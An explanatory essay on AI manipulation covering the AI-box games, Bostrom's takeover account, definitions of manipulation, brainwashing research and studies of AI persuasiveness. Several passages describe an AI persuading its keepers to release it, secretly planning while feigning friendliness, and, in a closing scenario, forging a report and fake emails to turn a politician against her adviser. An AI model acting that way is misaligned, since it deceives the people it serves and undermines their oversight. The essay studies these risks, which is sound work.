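# Can an AI system manipulate people or other AI systems, and how could we tell?

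## What the concern is and where it came from

AI safety is the field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how people might prevent it. One topic in the field is manipulation, which concerns whether an AI system could achieve its goals by changing people's minds, and whether those people would know. Such a system would only need someone who reads what it writes and has the power to act on it, so it could do this without a weapon or a stolen password.

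*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by AI systems, counts influencing other people's beliefs among the primary functions of language. Lawyers, friends and advertisers do it all the time, and people mostly don't object. So an AI system does nothing wrong merely by changing somebody's mind, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

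An AI system can influence one person, a group, or another AI system. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and turn the job down after the chatbot writes at length about the lonely first winter and only briefly about the salary. Five members of a hiring committee might each ask the same assistant to summarise the applications, arrive with the same favourite, and take their agreement as a sign that the candidate is good. A customer's assistant might write to a shop about a refund, receive a reply from the shop's assistant that the deadline has passed, and close the case without checking. These examples are invented, and it doesn't follow from any of them that someone planned the outcome, or even that the advice was bad.

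### The machinery

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every word that might come next, how probable that word is. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words.) Software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so that even a long answer comes about one word at a time. In symbols, the model computes

p(next word | context, weights)

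which reads: the probability of the next word, given the context and the weights.

The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. The context is the text the model reads before it answers, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and often documents, web pages or messages from other people and programs. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, though developers try to teach models to give some parts more authority than others. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same between conversations while the context changes with every message. Someone who wants a model to behave differently can therefore change its weights, which usually requires access to the model itself, or change its context, which may only require sending an email that the model will read.

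Developers set a model's weights by training it on text, often hundreds of billions of words or more. After each guess at the next word, they adjust the weights slightly to make the word that really came next more probable. Further training then pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes this later stage as deliberate training "to elicit specific psychological reactions from human users". A model can pick up persuasive phrasing from the text or the ratings without anyone programming it in.

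An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps, with little human direction. Usually, a language model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes the next command. An agent can send emails, edit files and exchange messages with other agents, so it has many more opportunities to influence somebody than a chatbot that only responds to questions.

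### The AI-box experiments

The worry is much older than these systems. Around 2002, people who discussed the dangers of machines far more intelligent than humans often proposed keeping such a machine in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single channel of communication to its programmers. The programmers would release it once it had convinced them that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought this would fail because the machine would talk them into releasing it. The usual reply was that the programmers could always refuse.

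Yudkowsky offered to settle the matter with a game. *AI-Box Experiments*, a message he sent to a mailing list in July 2002, describes the rules. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who had to listen for at least two hours as they typed to each other in a private chat channel. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him. Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20, and both released the AI. Yudkowsky later told the list that McFadzean had held out for around four hours.

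The players in these games had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game and said he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The person who plays the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, though within the story he can promise or threaten anything. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI, so tricking someone into typing the right words does not count. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation but may resist in any way he likes, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.

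Some of the rules favor the AI. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release it, and he may not consult his friends while he plays. The AI's player also decides the result of every test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say that the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure works. The gatekeeper therefore can't check any result for himself and can only decide whether it matters to him.

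One subscriber to the list called the whole thing ridiculous and asked what would stop the AI's player from lying. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the last word on what breaks the rules, and that the AI does not win until the gatekeeper himself announces its release. People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could not imagine anything, even from a machine of superhuman intelligence, that would convince them against their will. He said he wanted to show that they were wrong, and he thought the games did so.

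This has some force as a counterexample. The boxers claimed that nothing anyone typed could move them, and one gatekeeper who gives in is enough to refute that, at least for that gatekeeper and that game. If a human can persuade a gatekeeper by typing, a much better persuader presumably could too.

Nobody outside the games knows more than the outcome, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything else unless both consent. When another subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused on the grounds that readers would tell themselves they would never have fallen for that. He had a point, since people are poor judges of what would sway them. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether a particular gatekeeper gave in for a reason that wouldn't carry over to a real box. He might have got bored, or he might have thought a surprising result would make people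 take the danger seriously. A trusted third party could have read the logs and reported on this without publishing them.

Hal Finney, another subscriber, admired the result but pointed out this gap. He wondered whether the gatekeepers had really been committed, as they said they were. He asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that third parties question a gatekeeper in public before the game, so everyone could see how firm he was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

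The stakes are also hard to compare with those of a real case. Russell had put up no money, and letting the AI out cost him only the ten dollars Yudkowsky would otherwise have paid him. The keeper of a real machine might be risking everyone's life, which is a far better reason to refuse. But a real machine could also offer real cures and money, which the rules did not let Yudkowsky do.

Later games had mixed results. Yudkowsky played three more against people who offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. By his own account, he won the first, lost the next two, and stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported two wins, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and said the AI's task was much easier than most people assume. Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether the win as the AI had been luck,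 and lost both games. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a first-hand account by a losing gatekeeper.

These games can't provide a reliable success rate, because the players chose each other, partly on the basis of money, and winners have more reason to write about their games. The games do support the claim that some people who expect to hold firm against typed words give in. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

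### From the gatekeeper to the wider world

Later writers considered less extreme arrangements than a box with a human at the door. In 2012, *Thinking inside the box*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors, examined an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. The paper found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. One is that people act on the answers, so the system can still affect the world.

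Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and made the idea part of a general account of how a machine might gain power. He listed six "superpowers", the abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on them, they are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and making money. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support, and encourage courses of action that serve its goals. In Bostrom's takeover story, the system makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be friendly. He also adopted the argument about the box. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book in Reason, he expected a confined system to get out eventually because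 "human beings are not secure systems", which is nearly the wording Yudkowsky had used in 2002.

This changed the question in two ways. The possible targets expanded from one keeper to anyone the system could approach for support. Manipulation also became one tool among several, since a confined system might escape by persuasion or by hacking. A system that lacked social skills might acquire them by first getting better at AI research.

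*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the argument underlying this concern. Bostrom reasoned that a fairly small gain in brainpower had given humans enormous power over other animals, so a machine with a further gain would have enormous power over humans. Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains had come before humans appeared and had brought no such power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without enormous power over them. This is a good objection to the assumption that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power, but it weakens the concern about manipulation less, because that concern doesn't depend on the assumption. We can measure how well an AI system persuades people, whatever its general intelligence. Language models have also learned from an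 immense record of people trying to convince one another, which is a more obvious source of persuasive skill than brainpower alone.

Bostrom also counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system could fall far short of that standard and still do harm, because safeguards often depend on very few people. An engineer can grant a system access to a network, a manager can sign off a release, and an official can decide that a warning doesn't merit an inquiry. Persuading one such person can be enough to remove a safeguard, whereas swinging an election would require persuading a great many voters.

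A safeguard's vulnerability to manipulation depends on how many people must be persuaded to lift it. Suppose, for illustration, that five officials guard it and that an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. If any one official can lift the safeguard alone, the chance that it is lifted is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. This is why it matters that the 2002 game had a single gatekeeper, and why the variants that Yudkowsky proposed for others to try include a committee. But the lower figure assumes that the officials are persuaded independently. If the same AI system briefs all five, whatever misleads one of them may well mislead the rest.

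The concern also applies to AI systems that have no goal of escaping. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based largely on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, describes persuasion and manipulation as a natural and profitable use of AI that is easy to train for. If that is right, ordinary commercial incentives could lead to manipulative AI. Researchers also no longer rely on humans playing the part of the AI. In *Import AI 414*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark reported an experiment in which a language model was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers.

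### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about AI manipulation often conflate three questions. The first is whether the AI system influenced a person at all, meaning that the person would have believed or chosen something else if the system had written something different, or nothing. The second is whether the influence was manipulative, which depends on whether it worked through reasons the person could inspect and reject, or by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness. The third is whether the system controlled the person, so that their choice would have followed the system's aim whatever that aim was. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. A doctor's chatbot that uses sound evidence to persuade a patient to get vaccinated has influenced her without manipulating her, and a dishonest sales pitch can cause one purchase without giving the seller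 control over the next.

In the 2002 games, two men who had said they would keep the box shut opened it after hours of conversation. The conversation very probably influenced them, though Finney's doubt about their commitment applies even to this conclusion. Nobody can tell without the transcripts whether Yudkowsky manipulated them or gave them good reasons. To show control, he would have had to steer the same two gatekeepers to any choice he named, but he only ever asked them to open the box.

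## Persuasion, manipulation and mind control told apart

Even a full transcript of Yudkowsky's games might not settle whether he manipulated the gatekeepers, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They agree more about persuasion and coercion. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion takes away a person's options without impairing her judgement. Someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint is still reasoning well. Manipulation seems to lie between persuasion and coercion.

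*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), opens with an invented example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. His reasons haven't persuaded her and he won't use force, so he might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they all have in common.

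### What manipulation might be

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason is too narrow. A subliminal advert, if such adverts worked as people imagine, would fit this definition, because it would make a cinemagoer want a Coke without giving her anything to think about. But none of Irving's tactics fits it. Tonya still deliberates while he nags her. Expanding the definition to cover every influence that isn't strictly rational makes it too broad. Gruesome pictures of what smoking does to the body can move a smoker who already knows the facts, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives almost no evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day. Few people would call either of these manipulative.

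Other philosophers focus on concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, but it fits a teenager nagging for a new phone poorly, since the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open.

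Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that these cases aren't manipulation. If your friends parade martinis in front of you when they know you ought not to drink, you can see what they are doing and take it into account. If you can't resist, they have coerced you, and if you can but drink anyway, the decision was still yours, though you made it for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the definition without a good part of what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

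Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, broader than lying. In his view, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and misplaced rage. But Irving's sulking needs no trick, because Tonya correctly believes that he will sulk if she refuses.

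Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as sulking. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a history of informed consent, described a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Iago is a counterexample, because he can drop a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it, without pressing Othello to do anything. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept the counterexample and claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

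One response is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he described manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. He meant the second part to cover pressure. This handles the examples but doesn't explain why trickery and pressure are both called manipulation. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while the victim of pressure acts against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, in another 2025 book, denies that any strict definition will work. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine links them.

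A definition along Rudinow's lines is good enough for judging what an AI system has done, even though Cohen may well be right about the edge. On this definition, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness instead of offering reasons. An investigator can look for each of these methods in a transcript. In doubtful cases, it helps to follow the philosopher Anne Barnhill's advice and ask which feature of the influence makes people complain, and whether that feature is objectionable.

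### Systems without intentions

Many accounts of manipulation assume a manipulator who wants something, as Irving does from Tonya, but it is unclear whether a language model wants anything. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked how to think about systems that manipulate people although no designer meant them to. They reviewed four criteria that a definition might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

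A system has an incentive to change someone's mind if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. We can check for this by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward. The incentive exists if one of the paths runs through a person's beliefs or moods. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to steer people into a long series that they'll feel obliged to finish. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and some of these incentives are harmless. A program that chooses maths exercises, for instance, is useful only if it changes what pupils believe.

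Intent is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, adopts the same notion. It doesn't require the system to reason as a human does, and it separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Another definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would bring the result about, and benefited from it. Outsiders can't easily establish what a language model foresees.

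A more practical test is to block one tactic and see whether the system replaces it with another. Suppose a sales chatbot flatters customers just before they pay, and its developers stop the flattery. If the chatbot sells less but otherwise behaves as before, the flattery was probably a habit learned from its training text. If it starts falsely warning customers that stock is running low, something in the system is adjusting its behavior to make the sale.

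Covertness is the extent to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, since they class influence that she knows about and agrees to as persuasion, and influence that she knows about and objects to as coercion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition suits experiments, where the researchers chose the hidden objective themselves, but it would exclude a chatbot that openly nags. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* more carefully treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. It's also unclear what the person has to be unaware of. Almost nobody knows how recommender systems work internally, and if not knowing that were enough, nearly all of them would count as covert.

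People care about manipulation because of the harm it can do, but measuring that harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared without the system. People change anyway, often for the better, and somebody has to decide which changes count as harm. A careful study might show that a news feed made a reader more left-wing than she would otherwise have become, but it couldn't show that the change was bad for her.

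An AI system might be able to manipulate someone without intending to, since people apparently can. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents long before they can form the elaborate plans that some theories of manipulation require. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means. An algorithm that tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever sells most comes close to that description.

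The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the remaining options: one could insist that manipulation requires intent and conclude that algorithms never manipulate, accept that they manipulate in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. Lawyers have a similar choice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that they could find the intent in the designers, the product, its user, or the foreseeable effects, the last of which resembles negligence.

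Much of this dispute over intent is about blame. If a chatbot flatters a borrower into a ruinous loan, its influence on her is the same whether or not it intended anything, and we can judge from its messages whether it deceived her, pressured her or exploited a weakness. Intent matters more for predicting what a system will do, because one that is pursuing a result is likely to find another way to get it after its developers block the first.

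### A measure of control

None of these criteria measures how strong an influence is. For that, one can compare what people choose when the influencer favours an option with what they choose when it favours the alternative:

control = P(choice is X | influencer favours X) − P(choice is X | influencer favours the alternative)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose customers choose between two phone plans, A and B, with help from an AI adviser. For each customer, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which plan the adviser will favour. This preference is the adviser's slant. When the adviser favours A, 70 per cent of customers choose A. When it favours B, 40 per cent choose A. The difference, 0.30, is the effect of the slant.

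Customers fall into four groups, depending on what they would do in each case. Some would choose A whichever plan the adviser favoured, and some would always choose B. Followers would choose the plan it favoured, and defiers would choose the other one. The first probability is the share who always choose A plus the share of followers, and the second is the share who always choose A plus the share of defiers. The number is the difference between the two, so it equals the share of followers minus the share of defiers. If the example has no defiers, 40 per cent of customers would choose A regardless, 30 per cent would choose B regardless, and 30 per cent are followers.

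A value of one means complete control, because everyone chooses whatever the adviser promotes. Zero means no influence on average, although a fifth of the customers could be following the adviser while another fifth do the opposite. A negative value means that more people do the opposite than follow. The value applies to a particular choice and particular people, so an adviser could score 0.9 on toothpaste and nearly zero on whether to have children.

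The coin toss is important because people may do what was recommended for other reasons. When a forecaster recommends umbrellas on wet mornings, many people will carry one, but many of them will have decided to after seeing the rain themselves.

Political scientists have used this kind of comparison for decades. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power as a relation between people and argued that one could use his definition to rank United States senators by their power over legislation. He started from the intuition that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B otherwise would not, as quoted from his 1957 article in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*. William Riker later restated this in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* using the probability that B does something if A acts and the probability that B does it if A doesn't. The measure above replaces A's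 inaction with A's support for the other option, because control has to work in both directions. A baker who can talk anyone into a second slice of cake, but can't talk them out of it, has power over his customers in Dahl's sense but doesn't control what they eat.

A high value doesn't prove manipulation, because good advice changes choices too. For example, a village might have two wells, one of them contaminated, though not always the same one. Every week an inspector tests the water and puts an honest notice on the clean well, and everybody drinks from that well. The measure equals one, although the inspector hasn't deceived, pressured or exploited anybody. A low value doesn't rule out manipulation either. A chatbot whose lies change one choice in a hundred scores 0.01, which among a million users is 10,000 people.

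### Advisers who tell the truth

An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent plane crashes. You are likely to infer, wrongly, that your own flight is dangerous, and the speaker is counting on that. By most accounts this is deception, which means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false.

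Every adviser has to choose how to present the facts. A surgeon can say that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it after hearing the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that having to mention one figure first doesn't in itself justify choosing the more persuasive one, as some people conclude it does. Similarly, a man in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

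We can test a truthful adviser by checking whether its choice of facts depends on which option it favours. If it would have picked the same facts either way, they are probably there because they matter. If it mentions the crashes only when it favours staying at home, they are there to sway you. Checking a single answer for errors won't reveal this, because the answer contains none. We have to see what the adviser writes when it favours the other side.

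An honest adviser whom people always obey raises a different problem. Imagine that a doctor's patients take the better of two treatments 98 per cent of the time when she recommends it. She may be controlling them, or she may just be right and her patients can tell. Suppose that in an experiment she argued for the worse treatment. If 80 per cent of her patients still chose the better one, her score would be 0.98 − 0.80, or 0.18. If only 2 per cent did, it would be 0.96.

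In daily life nobody could tell the trusting patients from the discerning ones, because an honest doctor never tests whether they would reject bad advice. But the trusting patients depend entirely on her honesty and competence, and they would not notice if she made a mistake or a liar took her place. Control is worth measuring even where nobody has done anything wrong, because it shows how much damage a bad adviser could do in the same position.

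### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's short fantasy story *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), published on his blog and known to readers as the Whispering Earring, presents an extreme version of this case. The earring's advice is always better than what its wearer would have thought of herself, and it aims only at her happiness. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores that, the earring never repeats it.

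The earring first advises its wearer on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it whispers in hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and the wearer obeys them by reflex. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice. They usually ended up rich and much loved. When the priests prepared the bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, had wasted away.

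In the early stages the earring doesn't manipulate its wearer. It tells the truth, applies no pressure and recommends its own removal. She can still disobey it, and the story implies that some wearers did and were sorry. By the end her muscles follow the whisper directly, so they would presumably follow a malicious whisper too. The earring also bypasses her reasoning at that point, which makes this mind control in the strict sense. She got there through a series of choices, and she was glad of each one.

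Readers disagreed about whether this is bad. One said it doesn't matter who is living such a successful life, as long as somebody is. Scott asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived her life better than she could. Another thought the wasted brain made the story too easy, because it gives everyone an obvious reason to refuse. This reader imagined glasses that make bad choices look a little less attractive, with a dial that the wearer turns up herself, where it's much harder to say when she should stop.

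The essay *Contra the Usual Interpretation of the Whispering Earring* defends the earring. A commenter objected that the earring serves its wearer's goals by making different, more effective decisions than she would have made, and saw no reason to count that as her. A contributor to *Sadly the Whispering Earring* agreed that little of the original person would be left, but compared this to destroying a brain to scan it and run a copy, which the contributor would happily accept. They disagree about whether a good life has to be one you run yourself. In practice, that disagreement matters less than the story's assumption that the earring is never wrong, since nobody can say that of a real adviser.

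### Brainwashing

Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" to mean rewriting all or most of a person's mental states through magic, neurosurgery or indoctrination, which goes far beyond nagging. Engineers can do something similar to an AI system because they can edit its internal states. For humans, the nearest thing to evidence of this comes from research on brainwashing.

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to explain how the Chinese government seemed to get people to cooperate. Then American prisoners in the Korean War signed false confessions, and many Americans concluded that the captors had a technique for replacing a person's beliefs. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began interviewing former prisoners in 1953. He later studied 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had fled after being indoctrinated,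 many of them at universities. He met with some of them regularly for more than a year.

Lifton found that the captors controlled all information, demanded repeated confessions, and made cellmates pressure one another. These methods produced compliance, confusion and a great deal of fear. But in his 1961 book he rejected the popular idea that their technique was irresistible, and only a few of the Westerners still held their captors' views after release.

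The psychologist Edgar Schein, who also interviewed returning prisoners, preferred the term "coercive persuasion". In the process he described, captors first break down a prisoner's confidence in his old views and in himself, then offer new views through people he has come to depend on, and finally reward him for keeping them. Every step relies on the prisoner being unable to leave. Even so, the captors in Korea were much more successful at getting prisoners to collaborate than at converting them, which suggests that a guard may have nearly complete control over what a prisoner signs but hardly any over what he believes a year later. More than 4,000 American prisoners came home and 21 refused, though most of those 21 left China in later years.

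In the 1970s the idea of brainwashing moved from prison camps to new religious movements. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, argued that such groups could achieve similar results without locking anyone up. In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked her to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. The association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the task force's report in May 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue itself, although people have often cited its decision as if it had declared brainwashing a myth.

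Evidence from the groups themselves counted against the theory. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended Unification Church workshops near London in 1979, where recruiters supposedly brainwashed their guests. Around nine in ten didn't join, and many of those who joined soon left. Much of the testimony for the theory came from former members, some of whom had left only after their families had them seized and argued out of their beliefs. The theory was also hard to disprove, because its defenders could say that the technique had simply worn off whenever a recruit left. Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist, thought that his colleagues had dropped the idea too soon, and that it was better at explaining why some committed members find it so hard to leave than why people join.

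An AI system talking to people who can end the conversation is more like the recruiters than the prison guards, so it could do less with these methods than the guards did in Korea. But it might have other methods, and the failure of one technique doesn't show that every technique would fail.

The concept also failed in court when Steven Fishman, charged in California with mail fraud over a scheme to collect money from shareholders' lawsuits, tried to use it in an insanity defence. He claimed that the Church of Scientology had subjected him to thought reform, and offered Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe as expert witnesses. At that time the court admitted a scientific theory only if the relevant field generally accepted it. In 1990 the judge excluded their testimony on thought reform because scientists had not generally accepted that Lifton's and Schein's work on captives could be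 extended to people who had not been confined.

Courts found plain deception easier to handle. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed two former members of the Unification Church to sue it for fraud because they alleged that its recruiters had lied about which organisation they represented.

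## The argument that a powerful AI could manipulate people in charge

Most interrogators and recruiters failed to change what people believed, so anyone who thinks an AI system could bend the judgement of a minister or a chief executive needs a further argument. It has six premises:

1. Persuasion is a skill that grows with general ability.
2. There is much room above the best human persuaders.
3. An AI adviser would have more time than a human one, know its target better, run in many copies and reach into everything the target reads.
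4. People in charge would not discount its advice enough, because relying on it pays.
5. Rival advisers, human or AI, would not cancel the effect.
6. Some AI system would have aims that make manipulation worthwhile.

If all six hold, some AI system will probably manipulate people in charge eventually. The evidence is much better for some of the six than for others.

### Whether persuasion grows with ability

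Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models of different sizes argue about politics with British adults and measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computation moved people 1.59 points further. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such studies, attributes larger models' greater persuasiveness to the fact that they tend to write more coherently and reason better.

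The gain is slow, though, because it follows the logarithm of the computation. To move people another 10 points through size alone, a developer would need 10^(10/1.59), or about two million, times as much computation. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier study of written messages, found that the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and suggested that persuasiveness was nearing a ceiling. Size also stopped predicting persuasiveness once the study adjusted for how well each model completed the task. Large models may have done better mainly because small ones sometimes failed to complete it properly.

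But developers can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had received different later training. One moved people 3.5 points further than the other, slightly more than the gain their fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Conversations also moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than written messages did, so a limit on how persuasive written messages can be needn't apply to conversations. The premise still holds in a modified form, with persuasiveness depending more on how developers train a model than on its general ability. Developers could presumably increase persuasiveness by accident while trying to make a model more informative.

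### Caplan's ten words

No salesman, preacher or cult leader persuades everyone, but most people are probably susceptible to somebody. A system that used the salesman's approach on one person and the preacher's on another could persuade more people than either could, without needing a new technique. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also provides direct evidence that AI has some room to exceed human skill.

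Even if an AI could persuade better than any human, it might not be much better. Chess programs beat every human, but a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful child. Persuasion might be closer to noughts and crosses because the listener can always refuse. The famous persuaders of history are poor evidence that the limit of persuasion is high. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar and his wife, but largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. A reader of the forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that because persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce, we may already be much nearer the limit in persuasion than in mathematics.

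The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there are firm limits to what words can make people do. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe couldn't construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said, and Wiblin agreed.

Caplan is surely right about the ten words. Intelligence can't make up for every restriction, and even a superhuman chess program would struggle if it started with half its pieces. But his example involves a very short message and a very large request. A manipulator might have months, and it could do plenty of damage by getting an official to approve a release or stop listening to a colleague. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues only that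 a powerful AI system could get most people to do something slightly crazy, meaning a little outside what those around them consider reasonable. It leaves open whether an AI system could convince them that 1+1=3, and says it probably wouldn't need to.

Caplan also believes that words can influence people a great deal over a longer period. Earlier in the same interview, he said of the news that a psychologically normal person can hardly listen to a very biased source for long without picking up its views. Knowing about the bias doesn't help much, he said, because correcting for it all day is too much work. He used an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, of a school that teaches nothing but true stories about bad things that individual Jews have done. Every story would pass a fact-check, but the pupils would come away with an overwhelmingly false picture of Jews. If Caplan is right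 about this, an adviser could do serious harm without coming near the limit he describes.

### The adviser's advantages

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, list reasons why an AI system might persuade people better than a dedicated human could. It can write many replies and send the one most likely to work. It also doesn't get tired. If it is encouraging a patient to exercise, for example, it can check on her as often as is useful, while her doctor may not see her for months. It can also adjust what it tells her based on its conversations with every other patient.

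Hackenburg and colleagues tested the speechwriting advantage by having a model write at least twelve replies at each turn and a second model pick the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.32 points for the freely available models and only about 0.6 for the commercial ones. Giving the models information about the person added 0.43 points on average and never more than one, which is some evidence against the claim that an AI adviser would gain much from knowing its target. However, the models received only the person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that had read ten years of a minister's email would know far more, and the experiments didn't measure how much that would help.

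Burtell and Woodside also see disadvantages for AI systems. People judge whom to trust partly by gestures and manner, and an AI has no body. It also can't draw on first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it recommends. People may distrust a machine that belongs to a company they dislike, although they may also trust machines more than they trust humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that its human experts were talking to strangers, so a colleague of twenty years might still be more persuasive than the AI. But it also notes that labelling messages as AI-written hasn't made them less persuasive so far, and that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person who does. This suggests that an AI adviser would gain more from reaching more people than from making better arguments.

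*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* uses a story to illustrate how an AI system could reach someone through many channels. The AI tells a busy politician that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work that week. The AI fabricates a think tank report showing that his foreign-policy advice has usually been wrong. Constituents email to demand action on the issue he told her to ignore, and the AI wrote some of those emails. When she asks the AI for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments available.

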